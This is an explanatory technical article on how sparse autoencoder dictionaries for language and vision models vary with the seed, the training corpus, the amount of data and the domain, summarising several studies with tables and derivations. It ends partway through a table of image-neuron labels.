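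Both groups found that allowing more active latents lowers the overlap between TopK SAEs and that longer training raises it. Paulo and Belrose also found lower overlap in larger dictionaries. But when Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

SAEs trained with the same seed can look more consistent with each other than they should. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, and they suspect that the shared seed explains some of the good matches other researchers found between neighbouring layers of those models.

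### Changing the corpus

An informal experiment from 2025 compared the effect of the corpus with the effects of the seed and the SAE's design. The researcher trained 73 SAEs on GPT-2 small, a language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. The default was a TopK SAE on layer 8 with 12,288 latents, 16 of them active per token. To compare two SAEs, the researcher matched each latent in one to the latent in the other with the most similar decoder column.

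| What differed | Matched fraction |
|---|---|
| Corpus: TinyStories and RedPajama | 6.2% |
| Corpus: TinyStories and The Pile | 11.5% |
| Corpus: OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15.5% |
| Corpus: OpenWebText and RedPajama | 23.6% |
| Corpus: The Pile and RedPajama | 29.5% |
| Seed, on OpenWebText | 54.9% |
| Seed, on TinyStories | 55.7% |
| Type of SAE | 42.8–60.2% |
| Number of active latents | 33.1–55.5% |

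OpenWebText is a broad collection of web pages, and TinyStories consists of short stories in very simple language. About 1,900 of the 12,288 latents (15.45 per cent) in a dictionary trained on one corpus have a counterpart in the dictionary trained on the other. For two dictionaries trained on OpenWebText with different seeds, the figure is about 6,740 latents (54.85 per cent). The matched fraction between corpora is therefore 39 percentage points lower than the OpenWebText seed baseline, and 40 points lower than the TinyStories one.

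Even the two most similar corpora, The Pile and RedPajama, gave 29.5 per cent, lower than any figure for a change of seed, SAE type or number of active latents. On this evidence, the corpus affects a dictionary more than these other choices do.

The true gap might be even larger. The default setting used the same seed for every SAE, so the dictionaries from different corpora seem to have started from the same weights, which should make them more alike. The shared seed may also explain why two SAEs of different types on OpenWebText matched at 60.2 per cent, while two SAEs of the same type with different seeds matched at 54.9 per cent.

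The numbers are also less certain because best match can count one latent as the counterpart of several others. This clearly happened when the researcher compared a dictionary of 12,288 latents with one of 3,072 and found matches for 25.56 per cent of the larger dictionary. That is about 3,141 latents, more than the smaller dictionary contains. The problem should be less serious for dictionaries of equal size, and it would inflate the seed baseline as well as the corpus comparison.

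The experiment also used only two seeds, so there is no measure of how much the matched fractions would vary between repetitions. Chance seems unlikely to explain a gap of 39 points, but it might explain why one pair of broad corpora scored 23.6 per cent and another 29.5 per cent.

TinyStories is also an unusual corpus. Its stories contain no legal citations or computer code, so an SAE trained on them can't learn latents for either, and a low matched fraction is unsurprising. The result for The Pile and RedPajama is more relevant to someone choosing between two large web corpora, but the researcher did not publish a seed baseline for either corpus.

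The dictionaries may still have been changing when training ended. In a separate check, only about 70 per cent of features matched between 100 million and 400 million tokens of training, although the loss had barely changed. Longer training raises the overlap between seeds, so it might also raise the overlap between corpora, but the researcher did not have the budget to test this.

The SAEs reconstructed activations from the other corpora fairly well, with explained variance generally close to 1. A dictionary learned from TinyStories can therefore describe much of what GPT-2 does with web text, although few of its latents match those learned from web text. The low matched fraction shows that the two dictionaries use different vectors, but not that either is missing a large part of the activation space.

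### Changing the amount and selection of data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data while drawing all the text from one large web corpus, FineWeb. They studied three language models, Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, and four SAE designs: ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which keeps the largest coefficients across a batch of tokens) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). For each design, they trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

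Reconstruction quality hardly depended on the amount of training data. One measure of it, loss recovered, is 1 if the language model predicts the next token as well from the reconstruction as from the original activation, and 0 if it predicts no better than from an activation of all zeros. For a BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents and 80 active per token on Gemma-2-2B, loss recovered was 0.979 with 5 million training activations and 0.987 with 500 million.

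The latents changed much more. The figures below use the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose, with a threshold of 0.7 for both encoder and decoder:

| Shared with the 500M reference | 5M | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
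| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that two SAEs have learned the same latents. This also makes it less surprising that reconstruction transfers between OpenWebText and TinyStories.

Much of the change seems to be in how precisely the directions align. For the Gemma BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same counterpart for 67 per cent of latents, but only 2.2 per cent met the strict rule. Ghosh and colleagues describe these as recognisable counterparts that are not yet strongly aligned. The shared fraction therefore depends heavily on the threshold. For Qwen3-8B with BatchTopK and 50 million activations, it was 73 per cent at a threshold of 0.3, 49 at 0.5 and 18 at 0.7.

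Weakly aligned latents can't be assumed to be the same. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the small-data latent responded to medical terms, especially about cancer, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

The encoder and decoder matchings may agree partly because the paired latents started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. The tables also lack a figure for two 500-million SAEs with different seeds, so they don't show how much of the remaining mismatch is due to the smaller amount of data.

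The effect of the amount of data is also hard to separate from the effect of training length. Ghosh and colleagues report using the same number of training steps for every amount of data and using each activation only once. With their batch size of 2,048, a single pass takes about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and 244,000 for 500 million, so it is unclear how both statements can be true. If the small-data SAEs were trained for fewer steps, incomplete training may explain some of the mismatch.

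They also changed how they selected the activations. Random sampling keeps activations in roughly their original proportions. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already selected, which covers more of the space but favours unusual activations. For Gemma-2-2B, the 5 million activations selected by farthest-point sampling were 29 per cent longer on average than those in the full stream, whereas a random selection had the same average length as the full stream.

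Neither method was better overall. For the BatchTopK SAE above, farthest-point sampling lowered the loss recovered at 5 million activations from 0.979 to 0.951. Across all the models and designs tested, however, it gave better automated label scores in 79 per cent of comparisons. Selecting activations for variety can produce latents that are easier to describe but reconstruct typical text less well. The tables of shared latents don't separate results by selection method, so they can't show whether the method changes the directions more than the number of activations does.

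### When more data should lead to the same dictionary

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when two SAEs should end up with the same dictionary. Let *D̄*(θ) be the dictionary of an SAE with parameters θ, with every column scaled to length one. The distance between two dictionaries is

$$d_D(\theta,\theta') = \min_P \left\lVert \bar D(\theta) - \bar D(\theta')P \right\rVert_F$$

where *P* reorders the columns and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The distance is zero only if the dictionaries contain the same vectors. The theorem compares an SAE trained on *N* activations with another trained on a random fraction of them, such as 10 per cent. As *N* grows, the distance between their dictionaries approaches zero, provided that four conditions hold:

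- The SAEs have the same design and the same loss, averaged over the same population of activations.
- With enough data, the average loss on the training sample approaches the average loss on the population, for every possible choice of parameters.
- With enough data, training gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss on the sample.
- Every SAE with the lowest possible population loss has the same latents, apart from their order, and any clearly different set of latents has a clearly higher loss.

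The last condition is called identifiability. To see why the proof needs it, let *R*\* be the lowest possible population loss, *a* the largest gap between sample loss and population loss, and *η* the amount by which training misses the lowest sample loss. The trained SAE then has a population loss of at most

$$R^* + 2a + \eta$$

The gap *a* appears twice because the argument goes from the population to the sample and back. By the second and third conditions, *a* and *η* shrink towards zero, so the loss approaches *R*\*. Under identifiability, every clearly different dictionary has a clearly higher loss, so an SAE with nearly the lowest loss must have nearly the right dictionary. Both SAEs therefore approach the same dictionary, and their latents become more similar.

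Identifiability can easily fail. If activations are spread evenly in every direction of a plane, a dictionary of two perpendicular vectors has the same loss however it is rotated. Two SAEs could therefore both reach the lowest loss among such dictionaries and have no vector in common.

The argument also applies to SAEs trained on the same amount of data. If the conditions held, two SAEs with different seeds should converge as the data grow. Gerasimov and colleagues found a plateau, with about 8 per cent of latents still unstable after 10 billion tokens, which suggests that at least one condition fails in practice. Paulo and Belrose blame the loss function's many local optima, where training can stop. That would violate the third condition. The evidence on subspaces below suggests that identifiability fails.

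The first condition matters most for the choice of corpus. Two corpora contain different populations of activations, so they define different average losses, and the best dictionary for one may not be the best for the other. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect SAEs trained on different corpora to learn matching dictionaries, however much data each receives. The theorem also doesn't cover farthest-point sampling, because that method selects data based on the activations themselves.

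### What happens to latents that do not reappear

Two dictionaries with different latents may cover different parts of the activation space, or they may divide the same part differently. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for evidence of the second possibility in their 96 SAEs.

Unstable latents mattered less individually. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for this difference, still harmed the reconstructions and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones did. The unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automated labels, compared with 11 per cent of the labels for stable latents.

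The team then examined the unstable latents as a group. Their vectors were concentrated in fewer dimensions, with an effective rank of 59 to 65 per cent of the full space, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable latents. The main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE also closely approximated the unstable latents in another. This suggests that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different vectors within a common subspace.

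SAEs trained with different seeds can learn the same plane but different vectors within it. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with artificial 32-dimensional activations, which they created from a known dictionary of 100 vectors. The first 80 pointed in general directions, while the last 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly with each seed. They also learned the plane, but vectors from it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

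The evidence for real networks is less clear. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so an effective rank of 62 per cent corresponds to about 480 of them. A random subspace of that size would contain about 62 per cent of the squared length of a typical vector, so the finding depends on how far the real overlap exceeds that level. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

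Gerasimov and colleagues varied only the seed. If the explanation also applies when the corpus changes, it could account for the GPT-2 small results, in which few latents matched but reconstruction transferred. A test would compare the subspaces spanned by the unmatched latents of dictionaries trained on, say, OpenWebText and TinyStories, using dictionaries trained with two seeds on one corpus as the baseline.

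### Predicting stability from one run

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from measurements of a single run which latents would reappear in others. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds. A latent counted as stable if it had a match in both other dictionaries and unstable if it had a match in neither.

The best single predictor of whether a latent is stable was neighbour crowding, its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Each predictor's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5. Crowding scored 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often a latent is active. Combining six measurements raised the score to 0.869.

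Latents in crowded regions reappeared across seeds more often than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to give each seed more freedom to choose its vectors. The result seems to count against the idea that unstable latents are different choices within a common subspace, but the two need not conflict, because a subspace can be shared without being crowded.

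One possible explanation is that a latent in a crowded region passes the threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents were active on the same tokens. The median correlation between a stable latent and its best match was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, so most matches seem to be real.

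The predictor worked well on larger Pythia models but needed rescaling for GPT-2 small, where it scored 0.772 with rescaling and 0.414 without. It was also much less accurate when the team fitted it on SAEs after 50 million training tokens and used it after a billion. Between those two points, the share of stable latents among those the team classified rose from 15 to 76 per cent.

None of this work used a second corpus, but it suggests a way to compare two corpora without training several SAEs on each. With one SAE per corpus, a researcher could pick out the latents expected to reappear under a different seed and check how many have a counterpart in the other dictionary. If these latents are missing, the difference between the dictionaries is less likely to be due to the seed.

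### Dictionaries designed for consistency

Another approach is to change the training so that different runs agree more often. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the resulting dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had few unstable latents.

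Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the sparse autoencoder's encoder because they suspected that training on the coefficients it estimates in a single pass makes the dictionaries diverge. Their method, ConSDL, uses the classical approach of solving a separate optimisation problem to find the coefficients for each activation. It then readjusts the chosen coefficients without the sparsity penalty, which would otherwise make them too small, and updates the dictionary. A further penalty discourages dictionary vectors that are active together from becoming too similar.

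In tests on artificial activations whose true dictionary was known, a TopK SAE recovered a dictionary of 3,072 equally common vectors with an average similarity of 0.98. With about 12,000 vectors, the average similarity fell to 0.18. Recovery also got worse when some vectors were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text. ConSDL recovered the dictionary nearly perfectly in all 16 settings.

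These tests also support the use of seed comparisons, because across methods and settings, dictionaries that agreed more between seeds were closer to the true dictionary, with a correlation of 0.90. Choi and colleagues could measure only agreement in real networks, where the true dictionary is unknown. On two vision models and two language models, ConSDL's dictionaries were 17.6 per cent more consistent than the average of six kinds of SAE, and its coefficients were 35.9 per cent more consistent.

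Dictionaries that agree across seeds may still differ across corpora. Choi and colleagues describe an earlier method that restricts each dictionary vector to a weighted average of actual activations. This makes separate runs on one corpus more alike, but another corpus supplies different activations to average. The method could therefore raise the seed baseline without raising the matched fraction between corpora, which would widen the gap that researchers attribute to the data.

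## Why a dictionary follows its training data

Changing the corpus affects how often each concept occurs in an SAE's training data and which concepts occur together. Either can alter the latents, even when the network stays the same.

### Frequent concepts are worth more

Suppose that a latent for some concept lowers the loss by *s* on every token where the concept occurs and makes no difference elsewhere. If the concept occurs on a fraction *p* of the tokens, the latent lowers the average loss by

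$$\text{value} = p \times s$$

The saving *s* depends on how strongly the network represents the concept. Take a concept that adds a vector of length *c* to the activation, and assume that no other latent captures any of it. Without a latent for the concept, the squared error is *c*<sup>2</sup>. With a latent that points in the right direction and has coefficient *z*, the loss is (*c* − *z*)<sup>2</sup> + λ*z*, which is lowest at *z* = *c* − λ/2. The saving is then

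$$s = c^2 - \left[\left(\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 + \lambda\left(c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)\right] = \left(c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

With λ = 1, for example, a latent for a concept of length 1.9 lowers the loss by about 2 each time the concept is used. A latent for a concept shorter than λ/2 doesn't lower the loss, however common the concept is.

A new corpus mostly leaves *c* alone, because the network is the same, but it can change *p* a great deal. Here is an invented example with two concepts that compete for the last free place in a dictionary:

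| | Saving per use | Share of chat tokens | Value on chat | Share of web tokens | Value on web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00002 |
| Rival concept | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |

On chat text, the latent for harmful requests reduces the training loss 20 times as much as the latent for a second concept, so the best dictionary includes it. On web text, it reduces the loss only a fifth as much as the second latent, so the best dictionary includes the second latent instead. Both concepts occur in both corpora, and the network represents them the same way in both. A slightly wider dictionary would have room for both latents.

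In practice, how much a latent saves depends on which other latents are in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A dedicated latent for the city would then save less, because the other two already reconstruct part of its representation. A concept without its own latent may therefore still appear in the reconstruction.

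Templeton and colleagues also measured how a concept's frequency in the training data affects whether a dictionary has a latent for it. They took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. To test for a latent, they ran a prompt that named the concept through Claude 3 Sonnet and picked the five latents with the highest activations on the last token. Claude wrote labels for these latents, and a person judged whether any label was specifically about the concept. The researchers estimated each concept's frequency by counting its name in text similar to the SAE's training data.

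Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a latent, while those it rarely mentioned did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50 per cent chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents. The largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them.

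A concept's chance of having a latent rose gradually with its frequency instead of jumping at the threshold. One would expect this if the saving per use also matters, since the network can represent one concept more strongly than another that is equally common.

But Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text very similar to Sonnet's own pretraining data. A concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other, so they couldn't tell whether its frequency in the SAE data or in the pretraining data mattered. Perhaps Sonnet represented the rare elements only weakly, in which case training the SAEs on different data would not have helped much.

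### Web text and chat text on one network

An informal experiment from 2024 isolated the effect of the training data by keeping the network fixed. The researchers trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One SAE trained on web text from The Pile, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 latents and trained on 400 million tokens. The researchers wrapped the web text in the model's chat format so that both datasets had the same formatting.

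| Dictionary-training data | Variance explained on chat | Variance explained on web text | Active latents on chat | Active latents on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% | 74.2% | 57 | 71 |
| Web text | 75.4% | 80.8% | 75 | 63 |

Each SAE explained 5 to 7 percentage points more of the variance on its own corpus, with fewer active latents per token. These gaps are modest, so someone who looked only at them might conclude that either SAE would be adequate.

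The gap was much larger for one concept that matters for safety. Chat models have a "refusal direction", a concept vector that separates requests the model should refuse from harmless ones. The researchers computed it from 64 pairs of instructions, as the average activation on the last token of the harmful ones minus the average for the harmless ones. Passing the same activations through an SAE gives a reconstructed direction, which is a weighted sum of decoder columns:

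$$\hat r = \sum_i \left(\bar z_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right) w_i$$

Here *z̄<sub>i</sub>* is latent *i*'s average coefficient on each group. The researchers kept only the *k* latents with the largest differences, refitted their weights by linear regression, and measured the remaining error as a share of the direction's squared length. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to get a lower error than one latent from the chat SAE.

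The labels fit the frequency argument. The chat SAE's most important latent for refusal activated on the formatting tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. The web-text SAE's closest latent to the refusal direction activated on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", which suggests a broader concept of harm. The researchers offered an explanation based on intuition rather than measurement. They suggested that The Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but few harmful instructions, so a latent for the instructions would waste a dictionary entry.

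They then trained two more SAEs on the base version of the model, which had no chat training. The SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with web text. For this concept, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model version.

The experiment covers one model with half a billion parameters, one SAE design and one concept. It used only one SAE for each combination of model and corpus, so it has no baseline for variation between random seeds. A lucky seed probably does not explain the chat-data SAE's advantage, because a third SAE, trained only on the instructions in the chat data, also beat the web-text SAE. But all three comparisons used the same web-text SAE, which might have missed the refusal concept by chance.

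Other researchers reported in the same year that adding synthetic text about biological weapons to an SAE's training mixture gave it more latents on that subject. If that result holds up, people can partly control what a dictionary contains by changing how often a subject occurs in the training data.

### A proof, and the condition it needs

The frequency argument above treats each latent separately. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a version for whole dictionaries. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most *K* vectors from a fixed set of *M*, which they call atoms. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *p*<sub>2</sub> ≥ … be the shares of inputs on which the atoms are active, in order. A dictionary of *m* latents, with *m* smaller than *M*, can't hold all the atoms. The combined frequency of those beyond the *m* most common is

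$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

The theorem says that any dictionary whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible will recover every atom with

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where *C* does not depend on *m* or *M*. Atoms that are common enough in the training data therefore appear in the dictionary, whatever else the data contain. The order depends on frequency alone because the theorem assumes that all atoms vary over the same range of strengths, which makes the saving per use similar for each.

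The guarantee is weak in practice. If frequencies fall off as 1/*i*<sup>2</sup>, then *T*(*m*) is roughly proportional to 1/*m*, and the number of atoms the theorem covers is proportional to √*m*. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, √*m* is only 128. Peng and colleagues' simulated dictionaries recovered a much larger fraction than the theorem guarantees.

Dictionaries from two corpora should therefore share the atoms that are common in both. The team tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text and matched the decoder columns at a threshold of 0.7. Between 26 and 59 per cent of latents had a counterpart, and latents that were common in both collections were more likely to have one, as the theory predicts. Some of the collections overlap, which probably raised the higher figures, and the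 figures need a seed baseline for comparison.

The proof also requires that, for every pair of atoms, there is some minimum probability that one is absent when the other is present.

### Features that always occur together

Suppose that two features have directions *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> and that every training activation contains both or neither:

$$x = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2$$

If two features always occur together and their strengths keep the same ratio, with *z*<sub>2</sub> = *rz*<sub>1</sub>, then the activation is *x* = *z*<sub>1</sub>(*a*<sub>1</sub> + *ra*<sub>2</sub>), where *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are the features' directions. One latent that points along *a*<sub>1</sub> + *ra*<sub>2</sub> reconstructs this perfectly, and the sparsity penalty favours it over two. If the ratio varies, the SAE needs two latents, but many other pairs of vectors in the plane of *a*<sub>1</sub>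 and *a*<sub>2</sub> reconstruct the activations equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) concludes that no method based on reconstruction can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. More data from the same corpus won't help, because the corpus has no example of one feature without the other.

A milder version of the problem arises when features usually, but not always, occur together. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person wants to describe a tree on its own and has to add a second word meaning "no sidewalk". A merged latent is therefore less efficient the more often its parts occur separately.

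The earlier example with song titles and dates shows how the best dictionary depends on the corpus. When every sentence lay at (4, 3), with a title and a date, the dictionary with the single direction (0.8, 0.6) had the smallest penalty. Suppose the corpus also had sentences at (5, 0), with a title but no date. A dictionary with the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) can reconstruct each sentence with one coefficient of 5, and no dictionary of unit vectors can reconstruct a vector of length 5 with a smaller penalty. So the best dictionary has one latent for titles and one for titles with dates, but none for dates alone.

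In a corpus that also has dates on their own, at (0, 5), those two latents leave a squared error of at least 16 on each such sentence. With enough of these sentences, adding a separate latent for dates lowers the overall training loss. So three corpora can lead to three different dictionaries, even though the network represents titles and dates the same way in all three.

Features can also be related so that one implies the other. Every text about jazz is about music, for example. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the direction for music and *a<sub>j</sub>* the direction for jazz, Peng and colleagues note that for any μ ≥ 0

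$$z_ia_i + z_ja_j = (z_i + \mu z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \mu a_i)$$

The two sides give the same activation and have latents that are active on exactly the same inputs, but their directions for jazz differ. Two dictionaries could therefore agree on when every latent is active and still not match when their decoder columns are compared. This doesn't seem to explain many of the mismatches in the experiment, because matching latents by the correlation between their activations gave similar figures, from 22 to 61 per cent.

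### Training on one domain

If a web-text dictionary lacks the concepts that someone wants to study, one remedy is a wider dictionary, which has room for rarer concepts and is less likely to merge them. In Peng and colleagues' SAE with 4,096 latents, a single latent was active on both mathematical transforms and questions about the Transformers franchise, while an SAE with 131,072 latents had separate latents for these. But if the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet holds, a concept ten times rarer needs ten times as many live latents, and Templeton and colleagues expect the amount of training data to grow in proportion.

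The other remedy is to make the concept more common by training on text from the right domain. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) did this for medicine, training JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 models with about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens). On medical text, these SAEs explained 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance than Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on broad data.

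Some of the latents they found were clinical, such as one for infectious mononucleosis and one for fractures of the femur. Their examples of Gemma Scope latents active on the same kind of text include ones for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get". The mononucleosis latent had an automated label score of 1.00 and the "often" latent had 0.98, so a high label score doesn't mean that a latent is useful for the domain. Domain training didn't remove all superficial latents. One of the medical latents responded to "lapse", as in "prolapse", whether the text was about a heart valve or the uterus.

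O'Neill and colleagues also fitted a linear map to predict the SAEs' reconstruction error from the activation. If the map predicts the error well, the error still contains linear structure that the dictionary could have captured. The medical SAEs' error was smaller and harder to predict this way. The team concluded that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires.

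That conclusion goes too far. About 183,000 of the 195,000 examples come from a single set of medical entrance exam questions, so a small error on this data is weak evidence about doctors' notes or research papers. The dataset may also be too small. The team trained dictionaries with up to about a million latents. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, the rarest concepts in a dictionary with a million live latents would occur about 50 times in the whole training set. Ghosh and colleagues found that 50 million activations were too few to give their web-text SAEs a stable set of latents, and the same may be true of the medical SAEs.

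A domain-specific SAE isn't better by every measure, even on data from its own domain. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) compares SAEs for GPT-2 small on sentences that test whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts. SAEs trained on sentences from the test dataset had higher precision, while those trained on the broad RedPajama corpus had higher recall.

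The main cost of domain training appears on other text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, started with an SAE for Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on educational web pages. It explained 71.9 per cent of the variance on general text. They then continued its training on a billion tokens from each of three domains, making a separate SAE for each:

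| Domain | Domain text, original SAE | Domain text, retrained SAE | General text, retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 69.3% | 85.0% | 51.5% |
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 83.7% | 44.8% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% |

The retrained SAEs were also less sparse on general text, with 66 to 95 active latents per token instead of 50. The frequency argument predicts this for a dictionary of fixed width. A latent for a concept that never occurs in UN debates has a value of zero during retraining, so it is replaced by a latent for something else.

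Koriagin and colleagues avoid most of this loss by adding latents to the dictionary. They freeze the original SAE, train a second, much smaller one to predict the original's reconstruction error on the domain text, and sum the two outputs. The second SAE has 1,024 latents, about five of which are active at a time on domain text. Adding it raised the variance explained to 77.4 per cent on UN debates, 71.6 on chemistry and 72.5 on Russian, while the figure for general text stayed within 0.2 points of the original. These gains are between half and three quarters of those from full retraining.

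The new latents seem to fill gaps in the old dictionary. One responded to oxygen in chemical contexts, but its three nearest neighbours in the original SAE responded to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. In other cases the original SAE had a closer match. For example, the nearest neighbour of a new latent for energy values in chemistry was a latent for chemical reaction terms.

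The method needs a fair amount of data. When Koriagin and colleagues trained the second SAE on fewer than 100 million tokens, it could reduce the variance explained on general text by as much as 31 per cent. This loss became negligible only after about 200 million tokens, four times the size of the medical dataset above. Researchers studying a domain with little text may therefore have to choose between a general dictionary that misses the domain's concepts and a specialised one that is unreliable.

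### Sparse coding and an ordinary autoencoder on the same images

The frequency argument applies with or without a sparsity penalty, because any method that learns a limited set of vectors by reducing an average error can be expected to favour what is common in its data. One way to check this is to train a sparse and a non-sparse method on the same dataset and see whether both reflect its structure.

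Kim, Onweller and colleagues (2020), in *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding*, trained a sparse-coding model and a convolutional autoencoder on 1,000 information graphics, such as line graphs and bar charts. Each model's dictionary had 128 elements of 16 by 16 pixels, which describe patches of the images rather than the activations of another network. The sparse-coding model finds its coefficients through competition, in which each active element suppresses similar ones, while each element of the autoencoder responds to the image independently.

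Both methods learned elements that look like parts of charts, including red and blue diagonal lines, but the autoencoder did so only when random noise was added during training. Without noise, it produced no recognisable patterns. With a moderate amount, it learned edge detectors and line segments similar to those in the charts. With twice that amount, it also learned recognisable patterns, but training became unstable after about 120 passes through the data.

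The line segments are better evidence than the edge detectors, which are useful for almost any kind of image, and they suggest that a learned dictionary can take on the structure of its data without a sparsity penalty. The unrecognisable elements don't count against this, because the autoencoder also learned them from the charts, and people may just not see how they relate to the data. But Kim and colleagues used only one dataset, so their results don't show how much either dictionary would have changed with photographs instead of charts, or whether the sparse one would have changed more.

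Because of its sparsity, the sparse-coding model used only 5 of its 128 elements to reconstruct one patch of a chart, while the autoencoder used all 128. The autoencoder's red-line and blue-line elements also responded in nearly the same places, mostly where the image had fine detail, so someone who labelled them by their appearance would have been wrong about when they were active. Changes caused by new data are therefore easier to notice in a sparse dictionary, because more of its elements have a clear meaning that they can lose.

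## Concept vectors, probes and steering vectors under a change of data

Sparse and ordinary autoencoders both learn a large set of vectors, called a dictionary, without researchers specifying which concepts to find. Other methods start from concepts that researchers have named, such as "dog" or "harmful request", and don't learn a dictionary. If the results of these methods also change with the data, sparse coding can't be the only cause of dataset dependence.

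### Labelling image neurons from two sets of photographs

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one trained image classifier twice, using a different dataset each time. The classifier, a standard network called ResNet18, sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The datasets were ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), in which people have marked objects and their parts.

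To label individual neurons, they used a method from 2017 called Network Dissection. In this kind of network, a neuron produces a grid of values for each image, with one value for each region of the picture. Network Dissection sets a high threshold that the neuron exceeds in only a small share of regions, and marks the regions above it. It then compares those regions with the ones that people annotated for each concept. If *A<sub>i</sub>* is the area marked for the neuron in image *i*, and *C<sub>i</sub>* is the area annotated for the concept, the overlap is

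$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_i |A_i \cap C_i|}{\sum_i |A_i \cup C_i|}$$

This is the intersection over union from the example with pets, applied to areas of images instead of whole images. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest overlap, if that overlap exceeds 0.04. The dataset affects the activation threshold, the images and the list of possible labels.

The full list of results covers 123 neurons that had a label from both datasets. The labels were very different for 69 of them, although the main text of the paper says 60. Here are four of these neurons:

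| Neuron | ADE20k label and overlap | Pascal label and overlap | Overlap of the Pascal label on ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | Pool table, 0.069 | Horse, 0.171 | 0.011 |
| 257 | Tent, 0.042 | Bus, 0.279 | 0 |
| 172 | Car, 0.055 | Bus, 0.101 | 0 |
| 383 | Bed, 0.069 | Curtain, 0.079 | 0.064 |

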